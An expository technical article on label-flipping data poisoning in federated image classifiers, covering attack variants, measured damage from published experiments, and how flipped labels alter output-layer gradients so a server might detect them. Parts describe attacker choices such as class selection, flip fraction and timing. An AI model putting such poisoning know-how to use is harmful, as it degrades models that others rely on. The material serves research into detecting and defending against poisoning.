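# Label flipping in data poisoning and the signatures it leaves in model updates

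## Label flipping and what the training server sees

Label flipping is a data poisoning attack, which means it damages a machine learning model through the data the model learns from. The attacker changes the labels of training examples without changing the examples themselves. For example, the attacker might change the label on a photograph of a dog from "dog" to "cat". The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no access to its code.

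Researchers already knew of label flipping from classifiers trained in one place. The attack is harder to catch in federated learning, where many phones or organisations train one model together without sharing their data. The server that coordinates the training receives only each participant's changes to the model, so it cannot check the labels. It has to detect flipped labels from their effect on those changes, which is clearest in the last layer of a classifier.

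### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a neural network arranges in layers. The last layer, called the output layer, has one row of weights and one bias (a constant added to the result) for each class.

Training needs examples, each of them an input paired with a label. For every example the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gives the label a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

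loss = −log p(label)

Suppose the model is given a picture of a dog and assigns "dog" a probability of 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The loss is about 0.11 with the correct label and about 3.0 with the label flipped to "cat". The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the average loss rises fastest) and moves all parameters a small step in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

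This procedure doesn't check whether a label is correct. The picture with the flipped label produces a large loss, and the program adjusts the model to make "cat" more probable for similar pictures. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments with randomly corrupted labels in which neural networks overfitted to the wrong labels, which they had no inherent way to distinguish from the right ones.

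### One round of federated training

Federated learning got its name from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed to leave the data on users' devices and to send models back and forth instead. The participants are the clients, and training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and broadcasts the current global model to them.
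2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, for one epoch or several.
3. Each client returns the result. The difference between the model it returns and the model it received is the client's update.
4. The server averages the returned models, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

The averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client k returns the model w_k after training on n_k examples, and the chosen clients hold n examples between them, then

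new global model = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

which amounts to adding the weighted mean of the updates to the old global model. A client with a fifth of the data therefore moves the global model by a fifth of its own update, whatever that update contains.

McMahan and colleagues tested model averaging by training pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters produced a bad model, but when both started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg restarts every client from the same global model in every round, which also gives the server a common point from which to measure and compare the updates.

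How similar honest updates look depends on the data. Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) if they come from the same distribution, as when an experimenter randomly divides one dataset among the clients. Real users' data are rarely IID, because one person's photographs are not a fair sample of everybody's. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affect federated training, note that some experiments give each client only two classes, and that uneven labels push the clients' updates in different directions. This happens even without an attacker, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack when the data are non-IID.

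### What counts as label flipping

In the targeted form, the attacker chooses a source class and a target class, and relabels source-class examples as the target class. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, write this as source → target, so airplane → bird means pictures of airplanes are labelled "bird". Their attackers relabel every source-class example they hold, but an attacker can also relabel only some. The share relabelled is the flip fraction.

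Other experiments shift every label by one place. With Y classes, the rule in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) is

new label = (old label + 1) mod Y

so that among ten classes 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 9 wraps round to 0. Every class is then a source and a target at once. The attacker may also relabel at random. *FedNIA* (2025) models this with a fixed probability that any given label is wrong, and sets beside it a variant that picks on one class and scatters its examples over the others. Random relabelling of the whole dataset has no particular victim, and the attacker's aim is to make the model worse in general.

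A backdoor attack changes the inputs as well as the labels. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some training examples and labels them with a class he chooses. The trained model classifies ordinary images well but misclassifies images that contain the trigger. Label flipping uses no trigger and causes errors on ordinary inputs.

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, for example by multiplying it by ten or replacing it with noise before sending it. This can be powerful, but *FedEDAuth* (2026) points out that it generally requires access to the model's internals and the ability to modify local updates. A client that has only flipped labels sends the update exactly as its training program produced it.

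Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from the attack, because a careless client can hold the same wrong labels as a malicious one. In one set of experiments in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), 30% of clients have half or more of their labels replaced at random, which the paper treats as a matter of client quality. In another, 20% of clients relabel class 1 as class 0, which the paper treats as an attack. Random flipping differs from random error only in intent, which a server can't determine from an update. Systematically relabeling one class as another looks less like carelessness, though a client that misunderstood its instructions could also do it.

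### The attacker, the server and the missing data

In most of this literature, the attacker has limited powers. Tolpegin and colleagues assume that a certain percentage of clients are malicious because the attacker has added his own devices, taken over other people's or bribed their owners. Each malicious client can alter its own data, but not other clients' data, the loss function, the training program or the server's averaging. *AntiFLipper* (2025) restricts the attacker in the same way. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), 10 of the 50 clients shift all their labels but otherwise train normally.

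These limits apply to the attacker's actions, but not necessarily to his knowledge. Every client receives the global model, so a malicious client can inspect the model's parameters. The attackers in *FedNIA* can see their local model's architecture but know nothing about how the server combines the updates.

The server is honest and has access to the global model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of threats by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), explains that the server can also inspect each client's update unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. The server never receives examples or labels, and it isn't told which clients are malicious.

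In centralised training, one party holds every example, so the trainer can re-examine a suspicious picture, ask a second person to label it, or compare it with its nearest neighbours in the dataset. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that a federated server cannot use filters that compare neighbours, because it has no individual examples to compare.

Mass mislabelling against centralised systems is well documented, most clearly for mail filters. Web mail providers let users report a message as "not spam", and these reports serve as labels. Elie Bursztein, who worked on anti-abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to shift Gmail's classifier. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether these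 attempts shifted the classifier, or by how much.

The practice was older than that. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of such votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using bots to cast "not spam" votes from compromised accounts. Their clustering method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

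The defenders in both cases could see who had voted for what. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with its predecessor, and keeping a curated test set that a classifier must pass before release. A federated server can still test the global model if it has clean examples of its own, but it cannot inspect the reports.

### How much damage flipped labels do

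Tolpegin and colleagues measured the harm from label flipping in 2020, on networks that are small by present standards. They used two image datasets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothing). They divided the training images at random among 50 clients, so the data were IID. In each of 200 rounds, the server chose 5 clients, each client trained for one epoch, and the server took the plain mean of the results.

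Tolpegin and colleagues mainly measured source-class recall, the share of source-class test images that the final model classifies correctly. The table gives the loss in recall, in percentage points averaged over ten runs, for three of the six class pairs they tried.

| Malicious share | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dog → cat | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
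| Fashion-MNIST, trouser → dress | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt → T-shirt | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

One malicious client in fifty had almost no effect on these pairs, and five caused losses of 2 to 8 points. The severe losses occurred when 20% or more of clients were malicious, which is many for one attacker to control. Estimates of the harm in deployed systems are lower. The coat → shirt pair lost more at small malicious shares, but the paper's figures for it are hard to reconcile. The text reports a loss of about 20 points at a 10% share, but a table of class-by-class changes, apparently for the same share, lists about 10.

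Overall accuracy hides most of the damage. When 40% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell to 0%, but accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by no more than about seven points, and better recall for cats offset some of that loss. In the class-by-class table, recall for dogs fell by 6.1 points and recall for cats rose by 3.0, presumably because a model that answers "dog" less often also mistakes fewer cats for dogs. The eight remaining classes changed by 0.17 points in total. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack, especially with a hundred classes.

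The attack did not work best on the classes that the model already confuses. A cleanly trained model mistook 200 dogs for cats in the CIFAR-10 test set and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet airplane → bird did more damage than dog → cat at most of the malicious shares tested. Attackers may have better ways to choose classes than counting confusions. Raj P V and colleagues describe one attack that averages the internal features of each class and picks the two classes whose averages are closest.

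The flip fraction also seems to matter a lot. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) started from a model that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy, and let ten clients with non-IID data retrain only its output layer. They measured the attack success rate, the share of source-class test examples that the model assigns to the target class. Flipping became effective only when the attacker relabelled most of his source-class examples, so an attacker who flips a few labels to stay inconspicuous may gain very little. The amount of poisoned data reaching the average explained the attack's strength better than the nominal malicious share did. The attack success rate was 12.6% under plain FedAvg in the setting in which they later tested a defence.

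The timing of the attack mattered about as much as the number of malicious clients. Tolpegin and colleagues ran one series of experiments in which malicious clients took part only before round 75, by which point the model's accuracy was improving more slowly. Recall dropped during those rounds but recovered soon after the attack stopped, because the honest clients retrained the model on correct labels. It usually ended where it would have been without the attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer to settle.

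Attacks that began at round 75 left the model no such time to recover, so final recall depended on whether the last rounds included malicious clients. When 5 of 50 clients are malicious and each round draws 5 at random, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client. Final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% when the last round included one and 73.1% when it did not. For coats in Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 51.5% and 89.6%. Recall also varied between rounds, and could fall by 40 to 60 percentage points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before.

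An attacker can improve these odds by keeping his devices online when others are not, for example during the day if the system accepts only phones that are plugged in and on wi-fi. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the probability that each place in a round went to a malicious client from 0.6 to 0.9. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, source-class recall fell by more than 20 points. Below that share, the extra availability made little difference because the attacker had too few clients to fill the places.

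## How a flipped label changes the output-layer gradient

A label affects training only through the loss, so we can calculate its effect on the gradient. For the output layer, the calculation is short and exact, and it shows which parameters a flipped label changes, in which direction and by how much.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The layers below the output layer turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector a. For each class i, the output layer multiplies a by that class's row of weights w_i and adds the bias b_i. The result is the logit of class i:

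z_i = w_i · a + b_i

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Each probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. To compare them with the label, the training program writes the label as a vector y with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. If the label is class c, this vector is e_c. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, gives

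loss = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The gradient follows from differentiating this with respect to each logit. The first term contributes −1 if i is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The second term contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i again. The derivative for class i is therefore

δ_i = p_i − y_i

and δ_i is the error of output neuron i, the unit that computes the logit of class i. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, give the same derivation. The error is the probability the model predicted minus the probability the label calls for.

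One more application of the chain rule gives the gradients of the parameters themselves:

gradient of w_i = δ_i · a

gradient of b_i = δ_i

Each row of the weight gradient is the feature vector a multiplied by the error for that row's class. The labelled class has a negative error, so a gradient descent step moves its row of weights towards a and raises its logit for similar images. Every other row moves away from a, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to that class.

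Some derivations in the poisoning literature contain an extra factor. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, and Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, pass the output layer through an activation function before the softmax, and so multiply both gradients by the derivative of that function. The former paper works this out for ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that its derivative is 1 or 0. Ordinary classifiers use linear logits, as above, and the factor is then always 1. (The chain-rule step in the paper by Jebreel and colleagues also has a stray minus sign, but the result, p_i − y_i, is correct.)

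### The effect of one flipped label

Now take one image and one model, and calculate the error twice. Let s be the source class and t the target class. With the correct label the error is p − e_s, and with the flipped label it is p − e_t. The prediction p is the same in both cases, because it depends on the image and the parameters but not on the label. Subtracting the clean error from the flipped one gives

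(p − e_t) − (p − e_s) = e_s − e_t

The flip adds 1 to the error of the source class and subtracts 1 from the error of the target class. In the weight gradient, it adds the layer's input vector *a* to the source row and subtracts *a* from the target row. These changes are the same whether the model is right, wrong or untrained.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, use the same property to choose which labels an attacker should flip. Their gradient is linear in the labels, so they can drop the prediction term when comparing labellings. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the general version, in which label noise affects the cross-entropy gradient only through p − y.

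The flip leaves the gradient rows of all other classes unchanged at that step. If someone labels a dog as "cat", the gradient lowers the logit for "horse" by exactly as much as it would with the correct label. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer explain that the attacker and the honest clients have opposing aims for source-class examples but share the same objective for the unrelated classes. The match is exact only for one step in the output layer. The gradients in the lower layers change as well, since the error reaches them through the output weights. After further local steps, the predictions differ and the other output-layer rows change too.

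### The shift in a client's mean gradient

A client averages its gradient over many examples. Let q be the share of its examples that belong to the source class, f the flip fraction, and ā the mean feature vector of the flipped examples. The unflipped examples contribute the same amount with or without the attack, so only the flipped ones matter:

shift of the source row = q · f · ā

shift of the target row = −q · f · ā

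If a fraction q of a client's examples belong to the source class and the client flips a fraction f of them, the bias gradient rises by q · f for the source class and falls by q · f for the target class. For example, if a tenth of a client's pictures show dogs and it relabels all of them as cats, the bias gradient for "dog" rises by 0.1 and the one for "cat" falls by 0.1. If it relabels half of its dogs, both changes are 0.05 in size. In a small batch, the size of each change equals the share of flipped examples in that batch, so 4 flipped dogs among 32 pictures give a change of 0.125, and a batch without flipped dogs gives none.

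The unflipped dogs push the output-layer gradient in the opposite direction from the flipped ones. If the two groups look alike, the client's loss on its dogs is lowest when the model answers "cat" with probability f, the fraction of dogs flipped. Training on the client's data alone therefore favours "cat" over "dog" only when f exceeds one half. This may partly explain why Perifanis and Pavlidis found flipping effective only when the attacker relabelled most of his source-class examples.

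The result is different when the attacker moves every label up by one place. Class k then loses its own examples and receives those of class k − 1, so its row shifts by

q_k · ā_k − q_(k−1) · ā_(k−1)

where q_k and ā_k are the share and the mean feature vector of class k. If the classes are equally large, the bias shifts cancel completely, and at that step the client's bias gradient is identical to an honest one. The weight gradient still differs, because the mean features of two classes differ. A server that looked only at the biases could miss this attack, at least in the first step.

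An attacker who can only change labels also can't make the shift arbitrarily large, because he does not control the features. A lemma in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) covers softmax regression, a classifier that consists of an output layer alone, with non-negative inputs. However many labels a client poisons, its gradient differs from the honest clients' average gradient by at most 2√K times the length of the longest mean input vector of any client, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the multiplier is about 6.3. This limit is loose, since relabelling a whole class that makes up a tenth of the data shifts the weight gradient by only about 0.14 times the length of ā. The paper also derives a limit of the same form for honest clients with unequal data.

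### A three-class example

Suppose a model has three classes, the correct class is 1, and the attacker changes the label to 2. The table shows the clean and flipped errors for four predictions. The norm is the length of the error vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the angle is between the clean and flipped errors.

| Prediction p | Clean error | Flipped error | Clean norm | Flipped norm | Angle |
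|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 120° |
| (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | (−0.40, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.60, −0.75, 0.15) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 147° |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.90, −0.92, 0.02) | 0.13 | 1.29 | 168° |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (−0.95, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.05, −0.95, 0.90) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 65° |

In every row, the flipped error minus the clean error is (1, −1, 0). The angle between the clean and flipped weight gradients equals the angle between the clean and flipped errors, because each gradient is the outer product of its error and the same feature vector.

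When the model has learned nothing and gives every class the same probability, the clean and flipped errors have the same length, so no size threshold can separate them. Their directions, however, already differ by 120°. Once the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, size separates them too, because the flipped error is about ten times as long as the clean one. The two errors then point in almost opposite directions.

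The same happens during real training. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, note that the average probability of each wrong class is about 1/N in an untrained model with N classes, and approaches 0 as accuracy improves. The error on a correctly labelled example therefore shrinks towards zero, while the error on a flipped example approaches a length of √2, or about 1.41. According to *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024), mislabelled examples can therefore dominate the gradient after the early stage of training.

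The flipped examples' errors don't stay large indefinitely, however. The same paper describes how a network eventually memorises the wrong labels, so that its predictions for the flipped examples approach the target class and their errors shrink. Error size is therefore most useful after the model has learned the classes and before it has memorised the flipped labels. In federated training, Jebreel and colleagues expect the source and target errors to stay large because honest and malicious clients keep pulling the model in opposite directions.

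The initial angle also depends on the number of classes. If a model gives each of C classes the same probability, the cosine of the angle between the clean and flipped errors is −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, 96° for ten and just under 91° for a hundred, so with many classes the two errors start out nearly perpendicular.

The last row of the table is an exception because the model is confident in class 3, which is neither the source nor the target. Both errors therefore contain the same large entry for that class, which reduces the angle to 65°. An untrained model can behave like this. When Perifanis and Pavlidis attached a new, random output layer to a pretrained network, the network was confidently wrong on many images. Its average loss on ten classes was about 8.6, compared with 2.3 for a model that gives every class equal probability.

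Looking only at the source and target entries avoids the problem. In the last row, these are (−0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.95), which are 96° apart. In general, the dot product of the two shortened errors is

−p_s(1 − p_s) − p_t(1 − p_t)

This is negative for every possible prediction, so the angle always exceeds 90°. It therefore makes sense for a detector to examine the source and target rows separately from the rest of the layer, if it can identify them.

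All these angles compare an image with itself under two labels. A server cannot do this, since it never sees the clean version of a malicious client's gradient. It has to compare clients that hold different images, and an honest client can produce the same pattern. In one batch used by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the model confidently classified a correctly labelled sketch of a circle as a donut. The weight-gradient rows for the two classes had norms of 12.89 and 12.90, although the batch contained no donuts. The error for such a sketch is close to e_donut − e_circle, which is also how much the error would shift if a donut were relabelled as a circle. A single such gradient is therefore weak evidence of label flipping. A malicious client repeats the pattern across its source-class examples, whereas honest mistakes should be more scattered.

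### Signs and sums of the bias gradients

The bias gradient is easy to read because it has only one number for each class. For a single example, that number is between −1 and 0 for the labelled class and between 0 and 1 for every other class, so the only negative number identifies the label. Zhao and colleagues used this sign rule to recover private labels from the gradients of single examples, and got the right label in all 1,000 trials on each of three datasets.

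In a batch the errors are averaged, so the entry for class c becomes

(mean predicted probability of c) − (share of examples labelled c)

If no example has the label c, the second term is zero and the entry is positive. A negative entry therefore means that at least one example has the label c. The entry can still be positive when some examples have that label, if the model assigns c enough probability on the other examples.

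Perifanis and Pavlidis encountered this with five sketches, one each of a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. The model confidently predicted "line" for the triangle, which raised the entry for "line" to +0.0049. The entry for "sun", which did not occur in the batch, was lower at +0.0038, so even picking the five lowest entries would have chosen "sun" over "line". Perifanis and Pavlidis had selected sketches with a high loss, and the model misclassified all five, so such failures should be rarer on typical data.

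The rule applies to the labels the client trained on, which may not be the true ones. If an attacker relabels all his dog pictures, "dog" no longer occurs among his labels, so its bias entry is positive, as it would be for a client with no dog pictures. But the attacker's entry is larger. An accurate model still assigns his dog pictures a high probability of "dog", so if they make up a tenth of his data, the entry is roughly +0.1, while the other client's is close to zero.

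The bias gradients sum to zero because the predicted probabilities and the entries of the label vector each sum to 1. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, prove that the rows of the weight gradient also sum to the zero vector. A flip adds to one row what it subtracts from another, so the sum stays at zero and a server can't find flipped labels by checking it.

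*Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) warns that a negative value might not appear in the bias gradient of a batch. This is correct for any particular class, but the entries sum to zero, so at least one must be negative unless all are zero.

The signs of the weight gradients are harder to interpret because they also depend on the features. Many networks apply ReLU just before the output layer, so their features are never negative. In these networks, only the weights of classes in the batch can have negative gradients, as *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) points out. If the features can have either sign and the layer has no biases, the label may be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe a model that is completely certain of a wrong class. Only two rows of the gradient are then non-zero, and they are exact opposites, so their signs don't show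 which one belongs to the label.

Rounding can break the sign rule too. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that a computer may round a very confident prediction to exactly 1, which makes the error of the labelled class zero instead of negative.

Label smoothing is a more common complication. This training technique replaces the 1 in the label vector with a slightly smaller number and spreads the remainder over the classes. If the labelled class has a target of 0.90 and the model predicts 0.95, its error is +0.05, and the sign rule fails. The effect of a flip survives almost intact. With a smoothing strength of ε, spread evenly over all classes, the flipped error minus the clean error is

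(1 − ε)(e_s − e_t)

At ε = 0.1 the shift is a tenth smaller than before, and it still falls only on the source and target rows.

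## From one gradient to a client's whole update

Every step of a client's local training contributes to its update. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η,

update = −η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

where g_1 to g_T are the gradients of the T local steps. T can be large. In one experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, 20 clients trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Each client held 2,500 pictures and went through them three times in batches of 32, which makes about 235 steps per round.

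### How the shift builds up during local training

An honest and a malicious client have the same parameters only at the first step. After that, the malicious client's own model begins to learn the false label, its errors on the flipped examples shrink, and each further step adds less to the shift. The biases show this most simply. Over T steps with batches of equal size,

update of b_c = η · T · (share of examples labelled c − average predicted probability of c)

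where the average covers all examples and all steps. Chen and Vikalo derive the expected bias update over one epoch in a similar way, with a separate average for the examples that do not have the label c. If a client relabels all its dogs, the first term for "dog" is zero, so the predicted probability alone pulls the bias down. That probability falls as the client's model stops answering "dog", and the bias moves more and more slowly.

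Long local training therefore makes the updates of malicious and honest clients more similar in size. Suppose the global model gives every dog a 10% probability of "cat" and a 90% probability of "dog". In the first step, the malicious client's error is nine times as large as the honest client's. If both then train long enough that a constant error of 1 would have moved the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits by 20, the malicious client's gap moves by 4.9 and the honest client's moves by 1.1 in the other direction, so the ratio falls from nine to a little over four.

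The choice of optimiser also affects the length of the update. Jebreel and colleagues used momentum of 0.9, which carries each gradient over into later steps, so it can contribute up to ten times as much to the final update as it would without momentum. Adam, another common optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its gradients. With Adam, a client whose errors are nine times as large sends an update that is not much longer, although its direction still differs.

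### How the shift reaches the lower layers

The loss formula gives the first-step shift for every parameter in the network at once. The label affects only the first term of the loss, which is −z_t with the flipped label and −z_s with the correct one, so

flipped gradient − clean gradient = gradient of (z_s − z_t)

in whichever layer the parameter lies. For the output layer this gives the familiar +a in the source row and −a in the target row. For the feature vector itself it gives w_s − w_t, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The chain rule carries that difference back through the network:

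shift in lower-layer parameters = Jᵀ (w_s − w_t)

where J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to those parameters. Gradient descent subtracts the shift, which moves the features of dog pictures away from the "dog" weights and towards the "cat" weights. If the two weight vectors are similar, the lower layers receive a smaller shift.

The lower layers have no rows specific to the source or target class, so the shift there spreads over filters that other classes also use and that respond to edges, fur or background. In a ResNet18 with ten classes, the source and target rows hold 1,026 of the output layer's 5,130 parameters, or just under one in ten thousand of the parameters in the whole network.

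Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer give two further reasons why the attack should be hard to see in a whole update: early layers extract features that are not specific to any class, and most parameters in a deep network are redundant. Both reasons are plausible, but the number of parameters alone does not determine how visible the attack is. The angle between two updates depends on the length of the shift relative to the rest of the update, which has to be measured.

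### The stand-off between honest and malicious clients

In each round, the malicious clients pull the global model towards the false label and the honest clients pull it back. An idealised case shows where this ends. Suppose all source-class pictures are identical, a share m of them has been relabelled, and the model gives the remaining classes negligible probability. The average loss on these pictures over all clients is

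−(1 − m) · log(1 − p_t) − m · log p_t

where p_t is the probability of the target class. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_t = m. If a tenth of the dogs are labelled "cat", the model settles at a 10% probability of "cat".

At that point the errors for the source and target classes are

honest client: (−m, +m)

malicious client: (1 − m, −(1 − m))

The honest and malicious errors point in exactly opposite directions, and their sizes are in the ratio m to 1 − m. The malicious error is nine times as large as the honest one at m = 0.1, four times at 0.2 and one and a half times at 0.4. At m = 0.5 the two are the same size, so size does not distinguish malicious clients from honest ones. Above 0.5, the honest clients have the larger errors.

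Even with many local steps, the global model stops moving only when the weighted updates cancel, which still requires the malicious updates to be (1 − m)/m times as long as the honest ones. The extra steps do change the probability p_t at which the model settles. With m = 0.1 and the long local training of the dog example, p_t settles at about 0.04 instead of 0.10, so averaging after many steps favours the majority.

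### Why recall falls before half the labels are flipped

In the idealised case, the model keeps predicting "dog" as long as m is below one half, so the attack should have no effect on recall below that point and reduce it to zero above it. Perifanis and Pavlidis found something close to this in their sketch experiment, where circles were relabelled as donuts. With five malicious clients out of ten, the attackers had half the total weight in the average but only 21.4% of the circles. The attack success rate stayed at 0.6%, the same as without an attack. When every client was malicious, the rate reached 97.8%. So m in the calculation is the share of source-class examples rather than the share of clients.

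Their intermediate case fits less well. Three malicious clients held 64.3% of the circles, which should have been enough to make the model predict "donut", yet the attack success rate was only 12.6% after 50 rounds. The rate was still rising, so the model had not settled. The test circles were also easier than the clients' circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis had picked the clients' circles for their high loss, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the pretrained model's training data.

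Tolpegin and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch and measured large losses at malicious shares well below one half. At a share of 30%, for example, recall for dogs fell by about 50 points. Several assumptions of the idealised case fail in this setting.

Real pictures are not identical, and some dogs look like cats. Suppose a fraction r of the pictures that resemble a given one are cats and the rest are dogs. Relabelling a share m of the dogs as cats raises the proportion of "cat" labels from r to r + m(1 − r). "Cat" becomes the majority label if r exceeds 0.44 at m = 0.1, or 0.29 at m = 0.3. This must lower recall somewhat, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the airplane → bird attack lowered recall by 48 points at a 30% share even though a clean model rarely mistook airplanes for birds.

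The share of malicious clients also varies between rounds. If 15 of the 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 5, they form a majority in about 15% of rounds. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer removed this variation by using all 20 clients in every round. Source-class recall under FedAvg, averaged over the last ten rounds, still fell from 63.6% without an attack to 55.2% with two malicious clients and 44.0% with four. Partial participation therefore can't explain most of the loss at these shares.

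Memorisation may explain part of the difference from the calculation. A large network can learn the individual labels of distinct pictures instead of their average. It then tends to give a test picture the label of the training pictures it most resembles, some of which are flipped. If the single most similar training picture determined the label, a share m of the source-class test pictures would be misclassified, even at small m. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained only an output layer with 12,810 parameters on fixed features. Such a layer can memorise less, which may be why their results are closer to the calculation.

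### One client trained twice

Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect of a flip directly. They had one client train ResNet18 on its IID share of CIFAR-10 with correct labels, then relabelled that client's cat images as dogs and had it train again. The table compares the two results.

| Part of the update | Norm, clean | Norm, flipped | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
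| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Source and target rows | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output-layer rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The source and target rows behave as the gradient formula suggests: the angle between their clean and flipped versions is well over 90°, and the flipped version is almost three times as long. The other rows would have been identical in both versions after a single step, but after a few hundred steps they were 18° apart. Based on the figures in the table, the source and target rows account for more than 90% of the squared difference within the output layer.

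The whole updates, by contrast, look almost identical. This comparison calls for caution, because the norm of 351,123 is strangely large. Jebreel and colleagues divided each update by the learning rate of 0.01, so the update had a length of about 3,511. Spread over 11 million parameters, that is a typical change of about 1 per parameter in a single round, compared with about 0.01 for the output layer. Weights in a network like this are usually far smaller than 1, so changes in the weights alone are unlikely to have produced such a large norm.

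Batch normalisation is a possible cause. ResNet18 has 20 batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using running estimates of their mean and variance. PyTorch, which the experiment used, stores these estimates and a count of training steps alongside the weights. A program that subtracts all stored values would include both in the update, and the step counts would be the same for the clean and flipped runs. The paper does not say whether its whole update includes these values, so the 0.41° is weak evidence about how much the weights differed.

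Calculated from the norms and the angle, the difference between the two runs has a length of about 2,500 for the whole update and about 100 for the output layer. The rest of the update therefore changed much more in total than the output layer, but the difference is only 0.7% of the length of the whole update. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the flip, because two honest runs would also differ if the client shuffled its pictures differently, and the paper reports no such comparison.

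The table also has a smaller inconsistency. The output layer consists of the source and target rows plus the other rows, so their squared norms should add up to the layer's squared norm. They add up to 60 instead of 73 for the clean run and 92 instead of 100 for the flipped one. The measurement also covers only one client in one round, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

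### Many clients side by side

To see whether the pattern holds across clients, Jebreel and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted each client's update along the first two of these directions.

With a small network of about 22,000 parameters, 100 clients and IID images of handwritten digits, the 30 malicious updates separated easily from the honest ones, even in plots of the whole updates. With ResNet18 and 6 malicious clients out of 20, the malicious and honest updates were mixed together in plots of the whole updates, but they still separated clearly in the output layer and in the source and target rows. When the clients' class proportions were moderately unequal, only the source and target rows of ResNet18 gave a fairly clear separation.

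The malicious updates usually formed the denser cluster. This makes sense because every malicious client adds roughly the same vector to the same two rows, whereas honest clients differ from one another for many unrelated reasons. However, when each client held a single class, four clients with only sevens relabelled them as ones, and their updates were close to those of honest clients who really held ones.

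Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer show that a server can also miss the attack in the output layer if its measurements are too crude. With ResNet18, IID data and 4 malicious clients out of 20, the norms of the output-layer gradients and their angles to the average were too similar to tell malicious clients from honest ones. Reducing the same gradients to two principal components separated the two groups.

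All these plots are evidence that a separation exists, but they don't measure how often a detector relying on it would be wrong. They also use the true source and target classes, which a server would first have to identify.

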